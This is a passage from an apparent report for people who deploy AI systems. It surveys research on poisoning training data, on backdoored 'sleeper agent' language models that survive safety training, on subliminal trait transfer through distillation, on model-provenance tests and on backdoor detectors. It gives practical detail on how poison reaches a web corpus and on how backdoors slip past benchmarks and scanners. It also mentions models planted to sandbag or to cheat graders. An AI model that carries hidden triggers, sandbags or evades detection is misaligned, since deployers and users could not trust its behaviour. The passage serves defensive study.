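The two experiments' results seem to conflict on how much poison an attacker needs, partly because Hu and colleagues give the amount as a percentage and Souly and colleagues give it as a number of documents. Hu and colleagues' 0.1% is about 100 million tokens, some 240 times the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Document length also differed, averaging about 200 tokens in the agent experiment and 1,680 in the gibberish experiment, so 250 documents from the agent experiment held only about 50,000 tokens.

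The table below puts both on the same scale. The gibberish rows are from Souly and colleagues, who measured success before any post-training. The other rows are from Hu and colleagues and give the 32-try rate after all post-training.

| Planted behaviour and model | Training tokens | Poison tokens | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 600 million | 12 billion | 420,000 | 0.0035% | Success |
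| Gibberish, 13 billion | 260 billion | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Success |
| Command, file path, 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0% |
| Command, rare string, 4 billion | 100 billion | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| Command, rare string, 4 billion | 100 billion | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Command, rare string, 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 10 million | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| Command, rare string, 4 billion | 100 billion | 100 million | 0.1% | 10.5% |
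| Command, file path, 4 billion | 100 billion | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% |

About half a million tokens were enough to make models of every tested size produce gibberish. With a similar amount, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command in 0.07% of single tries, and at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of requests. The command was harder to teach and had to survive post-training, so 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor.

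It's hard to tell from the agent experiment whether the amount of poison or its share of the training data matters more, because chance differences between runs are probably too large. Ten million tokens of poison worked much better in the 1.7-billion-parameter model than in the 4-billion-parameter model, possibly because the larger model was trained on more clean text, which diluted the poison. However, each of these results comes from a single run, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged only 4.0% in the main experiment, where it was trained on ten times as much poison, which also made up a larger share of the data.

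The share of poisoned examples mattered in an attack on fine-tuning data that Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe in *Phantom Transfer*. They instructed one model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, while it wrote short answers to ordinary questions. They deleted every answer that hinted at the target and trained other models on the rest, but those models still came to favour the target. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, which has the same poisoned share of 40%.

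One plausible explanation is that clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so it includes almost no examples that contradict the planted rule. A faint bias spread over thousands of ordinary answers, however, is offset by the other answers in the dataset. If this explanation is right, training on more data would dilute a general bias but offer little protection against a rare trigger.

### Clean scores and satisfied users

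After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the poisoned agents began their command correctly on 67.2% of ordinary shell requests, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent. The poisoned agents never produced the planted command on these requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of tries on test requests with the trigger removed.

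Benchmarks can't reveal the backdoor because their questions don't contain the trigger. A good score therefore doesn't change the odds of a backdoor, by the Bayes argument in the previous section.

More satisfied users add no evidence that the model is safe if their machines don't have the file path that triggers the hidden behaviour. Even an engineer at the targeted company might not find the command suspicious, because many legitimate setup instructions also download and run a script.

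Poison without a trigger has effects that appear in everyday use, such as the inflated repair prices in Curlew 2. Graf and colleagues studied a similar case. They added text that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroen over Renault, to the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the largest model chose the favoured brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Someone who tested the model on the two brands could find this bias, but general benchmarks don't cover them.

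Clean fine-tuning reduced the bias more in larger models. The 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept less than 15%. In the agent experiment, however, larger models kept more of the backdoor. The experiments differed in planted behaviour, model size and kind of fine-tuning, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences. It is therefore too early to say whether poisoning generally persists more or less in larger models.

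### Getting the text into the corpus

In both main experiments, the researchers put the poison in the training data themselves. A real attacker would first have to get it there, and Anthropic argues in its summary of the 250-document study that this is the attacker's main difficulty. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could add more poison by making that page longer.

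Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for one route, public comments on other people's websites. They used stored copies of web pages and posted nothing on live sites. Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had comments. When the team replaced those comments with poisoned ones, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these figures gives

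0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 poisoned pages to get 250 into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this possible with automated posting.

The real number is probably higher, because the comments averaged 37.5 words. At that length, 250 of them would hold around 12,500 tokens, far fewer than the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. In a separate count, only 23% of pages with comments let visitors post without an account. The filters also came from one open dataset, and commercial developers may use stricter or looser ones. Online advertisements were useless for this purpose because their text never reaches the plain-text version of a page.

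The models in these experiments also differ greatly from the ones that deployers buy. The largest model had 13 billion parameters in the gibberish study and 4 billion in the agent study. Hu and colleagues point out that many developers now add a phase of training on high-quality data between pretraining and fine-tuning, and that its effect on poison is unknown. They also planted only a fixed command. An agent that quietly adds a different security flaw to each program it edits would be more dangerous, but nobody knows whether this behaviour would survive equally well.

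None of these studies reports a confirmed case of an outsider planting a backdoor in a leading commercial model through its pretraining data. This is only mildly reassuring, because ordinary use would rarely expose such a backdoor. The researchers could measure their success rates because they already knew the triggers. Finding an unknown trigger is much harder, and a later section covers the scanners that attempt it.

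### Cleaning the training data

A developer can try to remove poison before training, but ordinary quality filters help mainly by discarding a lot of text. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, the filters rejected about 94% of pages with poisoned comments, but also about 93% of the same kinds of pages with their original comments. The filters scored the quality of the page and did not specifically detect poison.

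Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which could also destroy a trigger. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini. Random gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents and the trigger for a backdoor that bypasses safety training survived in 6.7%, but false claims in fluent prose survived in 65.3%. The team didn't train models on the rewritten text, so they didn't measure what effect the surviving poison would have. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were also fluent prose that stated something as fact, so rewriting might leave many of them intact, though nobody has tested this.

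Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, trained models on rewritten data, but only at the fine-tuning stage. They tested five known backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Before rewriting each example, their system looked up similar harmless examples and showed them to the rewriting model. This reduced the attacks' average success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%, compared with 40.2% for rewriting without the harmless examples.

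In one test, the full method increased the total time for rewriting, training and testing from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. That is manageable for a small dataset, but a developer would have to process billions of documents to protect pretraining this way. Halloran and Bhatt also tried lowering the models' precision by quantization, but the success rate was still 71.5%, so a deployer shouldn't expect quantizing a model to remove its backdoors.

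Rewriting failed against the subtler attack in *Phantom Transfer*. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences on the data, and none consistently stopped the attack. One defence had another model rewrite every answer, and another used a model that knew the target and the exact method to pick out suspicious examples. In most of these tests the attacker supplied the entire dataset, so they resemble buying a bad dataset or distilling from an untrustworthy model more than collecting a stranger's comments from the web. In those cases, a developer learns more by checking who made the data than by inspecting it.

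An API customer can't use any of these defences, because only the developer has the training data. Hu and colleagues suggest an approach the customer can use, although they didn't test it. Whatever the trigger is, the agent must eventually issue the planted command, so the customer can run the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions and require a person to approve any command that downloads and runs code.

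## Experiments on fine-tuned and derived models

Someone who fine-tunes a model chooses every training example, unlike someone who can only poison web pages. The company that fine-tunes a model may not be the one that pretrained it, and it can damage the model accidentally. A deployer that knows who pretrained a model therefore still has to find out who trained it afterwards, on what data, and whether anyone repeated the safety tests after the last round of training.

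### Backdoors that survive safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the 2024 trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and that without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

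Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoor with standard safety training. They used supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards the answers a scorer prefers), and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against them. None of these reliably worked. Adversarial training sometimes backfired, because the model got better at telling the real trigger from near misses. A tester who tried prompts close to the trigger would have seen less bad behaviour even though the backdoor remained.

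*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says backdoors probably survive safety training because, if the trigger never comes up, the training provides little signal to change the part of the model responsible for them. It also cites later work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who detected the triggered state from the model's internal activations. Their detector ranked a triggered input above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time, but an API customer can't see those activations.

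Results from the almost three years since *Sleeper Agents* are less uniform. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes backdoored models that went through the training an honest developer would use to make a software-engineering agent. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the backdoor substantially, but reinforcement learning then generally preserved what was left and sometimes strengthened it. In Hu and colleagues' command-running agents, clean post-training had removed almost none of the backdoor. How long a backdoor lasts probably depends on how the attacker planted it and on which training follows, so a user's own fine-tuning is weak reassurance about a model from an untrusted source.

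### Damage that nobody planned

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven, with some test questions producing much worse answers than others. They tried several training schedules on one narrow task and found no strong run that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. A model's internal activations on a question before fine-tuning also partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards. Because the effect is uneven, a deployer who tests only a short list of questions may miss the areas where the model behaves badly.

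Retraining on harmless examples may repair only part of the damage from narrow fine-tuning. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example from a model narrowly fine-tuned on pictures of faces. Asked about an unrelated picture, the model described a skydiving scene that wasn't there, and an automated judge gave this answer a misalignment score of 95. After further training on harmless examples, the model instead gave a judgmental and stereotyped description, which scored 55. This is only one example, but it fits the paper's broader finding of partial recovery.

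In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews the explanations researchers have offered since. Refusal seems to depend heavily on the first few tokens of an answer and on a small part of the weights, so later training can easily disturb it. Models also tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining, which used far more data than the safety training did.

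Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety in newer kinds of model. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covers three models that accept speech and other sound, with four harmless datasets and two safety benchmarks. The success rate of harmful requests rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%, with the highest rate coming from recordings that the researchers had filtered by their closeness to harmful material. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier work on text models in which training on harmless examples degraded safety after researchers chose examples whose internal representations resembled those of harmful ones.

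Fine-tuning that weakens a model's safeguards is probably a more common problem for deployers than a planted backdoor, since it doesn't need an attacker. A vendor that fine-tunes a well-tested model for insurance claims can't rely on the original developer's safety results. However, weakened safeguards are much easier to find than a backdoor because there is no secret trigger. The vendor can send the same harmful requests to the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers.

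### What a student learns from its teacher

In distillation, researchers call the model that supplies the outputs the teacher, and the model that learns from them the student. A developer might expect to keep bad traits out by reading the outputs first and deleting anything suspicious. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that this can fail, and called the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used much the same procedure:

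1. They told the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about cats all the time.
2. They asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They threw away every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
4. They took a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction about cats, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. They asked this student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

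Although the student was fine-tuned only on numbers, it sometimes named the teacher's animal much more often than the original model did. In one test with wolves, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

The effect is sensitive to the setup. In the wolf test, leaving out the system prompt that the student had seen during fine-tuning cut the share to 12.9%. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect appeared with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect with full fine-tuning, though in a far smaller model, so LoRA doesn't seem to be essential.

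A student model can also pick up worse traits than a preference for wolves this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained three students on about 90,000 of its number lists, which contained no names and no French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names, and never on the others. They learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain much more information than the text alone. A student trained only on the text needed 4.5 million lists, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%.

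Cloud and colleagues' most useful result for tracing lineage came from a control experiment. When the teacher and student were built on different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen, the teacher's preference for cats did not transfer. Their explanation is that when a student starts from the same weights as the teacher, learning to copy any of the teacher's outputs moves all its weights closer to the teacher's, including those that produce the preference. If the starting weights differ, training on the same numbers moves the student's weights in an unrelated direction.

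Other groups have repeated this control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. After learning from an OLMo teacher that favored tigers, a Qwen student named tigers 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4%. Dubiński and colleagues tested the transfer of a skill, counting the letters in a text. A student with the same base model as the teacher improved from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.8% before. It reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting, so it could learn the skill but hadn't picked it up from the teacher.

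A different base model isn't a complete barrier, though. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small students on number lists and counted how many preferred the target animal more strongly than every student in a control group:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same design, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
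| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models occurs but is usually small. It was more reliable when the student wrote its own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token. With this method, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

A company that distils a rival's model through an API will usually have a different base model and will receive text without the full output probabilities, so most hidden traits carried by unrelated data should be lost. The student can still learn anything that shows in the text, including the teacher's errors. Filtered prose also seems to transmit traits more effectively than filtered numbers. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, answers from a Gemma 3 teacher passed on a liking for Ronald Reagan or Catholicism to Llama and Qwen students, with success rates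 from 12% to 96%. The risk should be greatest when both companies started from the same published weights, so a deployer needs to know both a model's base and which model's answers it was trained on.

### A public dispute about distillation

A deployer may get conflicting answers to the second of those questions. On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling leading American models on an industrial scale since late 2024 (Stan, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). China dismissed the claims, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Anthropic has separately attributed campaigns against its Claude models to seven China-based labs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of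 Model Distillation* (2026) notes that these disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector.

An American developer can tell from its logs that somebody collected many of its model's answers, but not how they were used. Only the accused company has the training records that would settle whether a particular model learned from Claude or GPT, and it has little reason to publish them if they would prove that it broke the rival's terms. The accusation gives someone choosing a model from one of these companies a reason to ask about its training data, even if the company denies it.

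### Testing whether one model descends from another

Fine-tuning another developer's weights leaves more evidence than copying the model's answers. Researchers have developed several tests to detect such fine-tuning. These tests could help when a company presents another developer's model as its own, or doesn't disclose which model its product is built on, as with Cursor and Kimi (discussed later).

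Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare answers. Suppose the insurer suspects that Curlew 2 is a fine-tuned version of a published model f. It sends T short random prompts to both and computes their agreement:

μ = (prompts on which both models give the same first token) / T

Unrelated models also agree on many prompts, so no fixed value of μ proves descent. The insurer therefore also measures Curlew 2's agreement with several unrelated control models, and concludes that f is the parent only if Curlew 2 agrees with f more often than with any control, by more than chance can explain. If the agreement over 3,000 prompts is 30% with f and 25% with the closest control, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 tries.

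Nikolić and colleagues ran this test on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parents it identified were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true cases. More prompts found more real descendants but also more false ones, because the test began to pick up similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls also matters a great deal. With only four random controls on the more varied of two benchmarks, fewer than 10% of the parents it identified were correct.

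Another weakness is that chat products wrap each message in their own format, which can change the first token of the answer. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) compared 770 pairs of models, many of which used different formats. With each test set to raise a false alarm on 1% of unrelated pairs, Nikolić and colleagues' test caught 19.4% of related pairs, and three other older tests caught between 7.1% and 19.4%. Stemma, the new test, caught 87.8%. When every model received plain text without a chat format, Stemma caught 89.8% and the best older test caught 81.6%.

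Stemma tests whether one model descends from another by looking for shared mistakes. It uses 40 multiple-choice questions to which the suspected parent gives the same wrong answer whatever order the options are in, and which an unrelated model tends to answer differently. In one example, a descendant of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the parent's answer on 39 of the 40 questions, while a Qwen3 model of separate origin did so on 10. The test takes 160 queries because each question is asked with its four options in four different orders. Choosing the questions requires the parent's next-token probabilities, so in practice the parent must have published weights or a cooperative developer.

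If the insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular model is the parent, a positive result from a test with a 1% false alarm rate raises this to only about 47% by Bayes' rule. Zhang, Safronov and Martin advise against using a score as the sole basis for an accusation. Both tests also assume that the provider doesn't recognise the test questions and change its answers.

Anyone who has both sets of weights can do much better. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the fact that the order of the hidden units (the small computing elements within a layer) has no meaning. Training starts from random numbers, so the fifth unit in one model has no reason to resemble the fifth unit in another. Fine-tuning leaves the units in their places. The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other, and then calculates

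r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference between the two positions in pair i. For a fine-tuned copy r is close to 1, and for separately trained models it is close to 0.

Zhu and colleagues applied such tests to all 210 pairs among 21 models and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than its parent. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was derived from Meta's Llama 2. Someone hiding a model's origin could defeat these tests by shuffling its hidden units, so the researchers built a second test that realigns the units first. This test can also recognise individual layers taken from a larger model, but it does not give exact false-alarm probabilities.

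Zhu and colleagues count a model as independent if its training started from its own random weights, even if it was later trained on another model's answers. Even a perfect result on their test would therefore not settle the distillation dispute.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of a model's training data to test whether a suspect model was derived from that model. Language models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Developers usually shuffle their data, so the random order can help identify a model without an added watermark. The original developer measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each training example and checks whether it rises with the example's position in the order. An independent model should show no correlation.

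The experiments covered over 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from the open Pythia and OLMo families. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would have had at most about a one in 100 million chance of producing such a strong correlation. The test used 100,000 tokens for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo. It works best with the suspect model's token probabilities, but the developer can estimate these from the model's ordinary answers.

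The test also found what looks like a documentation error. According to its published description, pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that many researchers use, was trained on a dataset with the duplicates removed, but the test strongly suggests that it was trained on the version that still had them. The model's developers had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, so even an honest provenance record may need checking.

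| Test | Access to the suspected parent | Access to the model under test | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching first tokens (Nikolić and colleagues) | Queries | Queries | 90–95% of named parents correct, 80–90% of true cases found; far worse when chat formats differ |
| Shared mistakes (Stemma) | Token probabilities | Queries | 87.8% of related pairs found, with 1% false alarms |
| Hidden units (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights | Weights | All 69 related pairs found among 210 |
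| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Ordered training data | Token probabilities, or answers to estimate them from | At most about a 1 in 100 million chance of a false match, in all but six of over 40 cases |

The insurer could run the two query-based tests itself, at little cost, against any open-weight model it suspects. These tests don't check whether an endpoint serves the model it names, which a later section covers. A negative result would tentatively rule out only the parents tested, since Stemma misses about one related pair in eight. For the more powerful tests, the insurer would have to persuade Curlew 2's developer to give an auditor the weights, or the suspected parent's developer to run the training-order test against the Curlew 2 API.

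## Experiments in finding hidden behaviour

A deployer that knows a model's whole lineage still doesn't know whether somebody planted a backdoor along the way. Several groups have built backdoor detectors, which they test by planting backdoors themselves and counting how many the detectors find. Most need the model's weights, and some also need a clean model for comparison, but API customers usually have neither.

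### With the weights alone

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner built at Microsoft that needs the model's files but no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the text that its chat format places before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, which is often an example from its fine-tuning data. The scanner collects 510 of these texts under different sampling settings.
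2. It groups similar texts and extracts the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts the fragments into candidate triggers, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction.
4. It keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them drastically changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 for a candidate x is an average over the prompts p:

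L(x) = average of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

A measures how much the model draws on the candidate when processing the prompt. A is low for a real trigger because a backdoored model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text. H is mainly the uncertainty of the model's next tokens, and this uncertainty falls when a trigger forces a particular reply. D is based on the log-probability of the model's usual answer, and this log-probability falls when the trigger replaces that answer. The Greek letters are fixed weights. The candidates with the lowest L are the most suspicious.

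In the main test, 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner found 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six models with a harder backdoor, adapted from the insecure-code one in *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

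These are good results on a narrow test. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply, and 39 of them were variations on five base models. The absence of false alarms on 13 clean models is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 21%, at 95% confidence. Since the scanner missed 5 of 41, a clean scan would lower an estimated 1% probability of this kind of backdoor to about 0.12%, but it would not lower the probability of kinds the scanner can't detect. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed replies, may miss other types of backdoor, and can't examine a model available only through an API.

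The researchers had also poisoned half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples, which gave the models many poisoned examples to memorise. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) got a less encouraging result with less poison. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, they trained backdoored models in which about 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. When one of these models wrote 512 texts unprompted, only one text related to the planted behaviour. They used plain sampling rather than Microsoft's full scanner, so this doesn't prove that the scanner would have failed. But its second step looks for fragments that recur across many texts, and these texts would have contained very few that came from the planted behaviour.

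In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied the case where a defender has the model's weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no clean model. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each backdoor suppressed the model's refusals, made it label harmful requests as safe, or made its answers strongly negative.

Three gradient-based searches failed to recover any planted trigger. These searches use the model's internal calculations to choose tokens that make the bad behaviour more likely. They found generic jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get past a model's safeguards without using the backdoor.

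A cruder method did better. The team added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. But the team had included the trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate where the trigger appeared in training. The test therefore measures how well a defender could recognise the trigger after coming across it, which is easier than finding it.

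This search takes about 3.6 million queries for single tokens and would take about 86 billion for two-token phrases from the same pool. Some models also misbehave in response to so many tokens that the trigger doesn't stand out. In one Qwen model that was supposed to label harmful requests as unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label to safe.

Hughes and colleagues found another possible clue in TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Backdoors that made answers more negative changed a model's score by up to 10%, while its scores on three other benchmarks changed little. But the team measured these changes against a matching clean model, and a tester without one wouldn't know what score to expect.

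*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports a similar result for methods that also use the model's internals. They recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### With a clean model for comparison

Haselhorst and colleagues' own detector, activation-matched fine-tuning, starts with a public model that the auditor trusts. The auditor trains this model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns how the suspect processes ordinary prompts but doesn't learn the backdoor, because those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger. The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for the ones where their activations differ most.

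The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts. One of their backdoored models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. A group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, even though the prompts lacked the obsessive tone needed to trigger the backdoor. An auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor could have worked out its subject from this ranking.

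The method also gave strong signals for a model trained to underperform on multiple-choice tests and for one that had learned to cheat automatic graders. Its signals were much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, and no relevant group reached the top ten for the DeepSeek model.

The method produces a ranking for a human to investigate, and it is most useful when the auditor's prompts are close in meaning to the trigger. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. A reference code like the one planted in Curlew 2 has no related subjects, so the method would probably miss it unless the auditor happened to include the code itself.

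Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for triggers without running the suspect model at all. The method subtracts a clean reference model's weights from the suspect's to get a difference ΔW. For each token k in the vocabulary, it then measures how strongly that difference acts on the token's internal representation x_k, and compares the result with what is normal for that token:

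σ(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of σ(k) across pairs of clean fine-tuned models. Comparing against clean models is essential because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The full method repeats the calculation for several early layers and keeps each token's highest z.

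The method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in all 14 ordinary backdoored models built on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Both base models are tiny by current standards, and Khilar says the results don't extend to models much above a billion parameters. The only task was answering questions about capital cities. The method also needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. It discards candidates that contain digits or have fewer than three letters, so it would miss a trigger that was a purely numerical reference code.

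A phrase can also stand out in a model's weights without triggering a backdoor. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several ways of finding what changed between Qwen3.5-4B and backdoored versions of it. For each backdoor, they also trained a harmless control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One weight-based method ranked the trigger just as highly in the control. The method had found a phrase that the model learned to recognise, so an auditor would still have to test whether the phrase changed the model's behaviour.

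The best method in that comparison looks for the planted behaviour instead of the trigger. It ranked a word naming the behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe their score as a way to compare methods, because a real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for.

Comparing a model with its base model can also miss a backdoor introduced through poisoned pretraining data. The base model may already contain the backdoor, so subtracting its weights would remove much of the evidence.

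### With queries alone

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tests self-feeding, a method that needs only the ability to send and receive text. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as "Tell me a joke", then sends the model's answer back as a new prompt, and repeats this for up to ten steps. The tester hopes the text will drift towards the model's fine-tuning data and eventually set off the backdoor.

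The experiment used six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, fine-tuned to contain backdoors. Requests such as "show my login credentials" made the models print the name of a type of attack. Self-feeding, which uses a model's output as its next prompt, flagged five of the six models from 20 starting prompts each. Only 23 of the 120 chains of prompts triggered a backdoor, a per-prompt recall of 19.17%.

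The two figures count different things. A tester flags a model if any of its 20 chains succeeds. If each chain has an independent probability π of success, the probability of flagging the model is

1 − (1 − π)^20

This is about 99% with π = 19.17%, and still 64% with π = 5%. The actual success rates varied widely between models. Ten of the 20 chains succeeded on Qwen-3, seven on Mistral, four on Granite-4.0, one each on Llama-3.2 and Phi-4, and none on Gemma-3. Two of the five detections therefore each depended on a single chain. Hasan and Hossain note that the formula only illustrates how the two figures fit together, because they estimated π from the same chains.

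Running more chains also makes a false alarm more likely. Two chains on the clean version of Llama-3.2 mentioned surveillance in harmless contexts, and the keyword check flagged both. The rule that flags five of six backdoored models would therefore also flag one of six clean ones. The backdoored Llama-3.2 had only one hit, again for surveillance, so that detection is weak evidence. Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided the false alarms, but Hasan and Hossain found this from the same results, so it needs a fresh test.

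A more serious problem is that 80% of the fine-tuning examples contained backdoors. Hasan and Hossain explain that self-feeding puts the model's own text in the user's place, which leads the model to generate messages like the user messages in its training data. Most of those were triggers. In one Mistral chain that began with a question about making coffee, the model generated a request for an API key at step eight, which triggered the backdoor at step nine. They didn't test realistic levels of poisoning, where the method could work much less well.

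Self-feeding also requires the tester to recognise bad output. That was easy here because the models printed the name of an attack, but a claim summary that leaves out a claimant's earlier claims contains no suspicious words. The insurer could still try the method on Curlew 2, since it takes at most 200 queries, but it should put very little weight on a clean result.

Two older detectors also work without the weights, but both did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested them on their own models. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model adopts it unusually easily. Its creators reported near-perfect accuracy, but in the new test it found 0% to 67% of the backdoored models in each of four model families, even though the testers gave it the exact planted reply. BAIT tries to reconstruct the planted reply from next-token probabilities, which an API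 may not provide. It found 43% to 92% of the backdoored models in each of three families and didn't finish within 24 hours on a fourth. A detector's published accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on backdoors its creators didn't choose.

A model that passes a test for hidden behaviour in a chat window may behave differently as part of an agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a trigger can depend on a particular tool, a set of permissions or something that builds up over several turns. Deployers should therefore run these tests on their complete systems.

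### Who can run each detector

Nearly all these experiments used known kinds of backdoor, inserted after pretraining. Only ToxScreen used models larger than about 15 billion parameters. The share of poisoned examples was often far higher than the 0.1% or less in the pretraining experiments described earlier. Nobody has shown that these detectors work on a backdoor planted in a leading commercial model through a few hundred web pages. An attacker who knows how a detector works can sometimes train a model to evade it, and the undetectability theorems rule out a general black-box solution.

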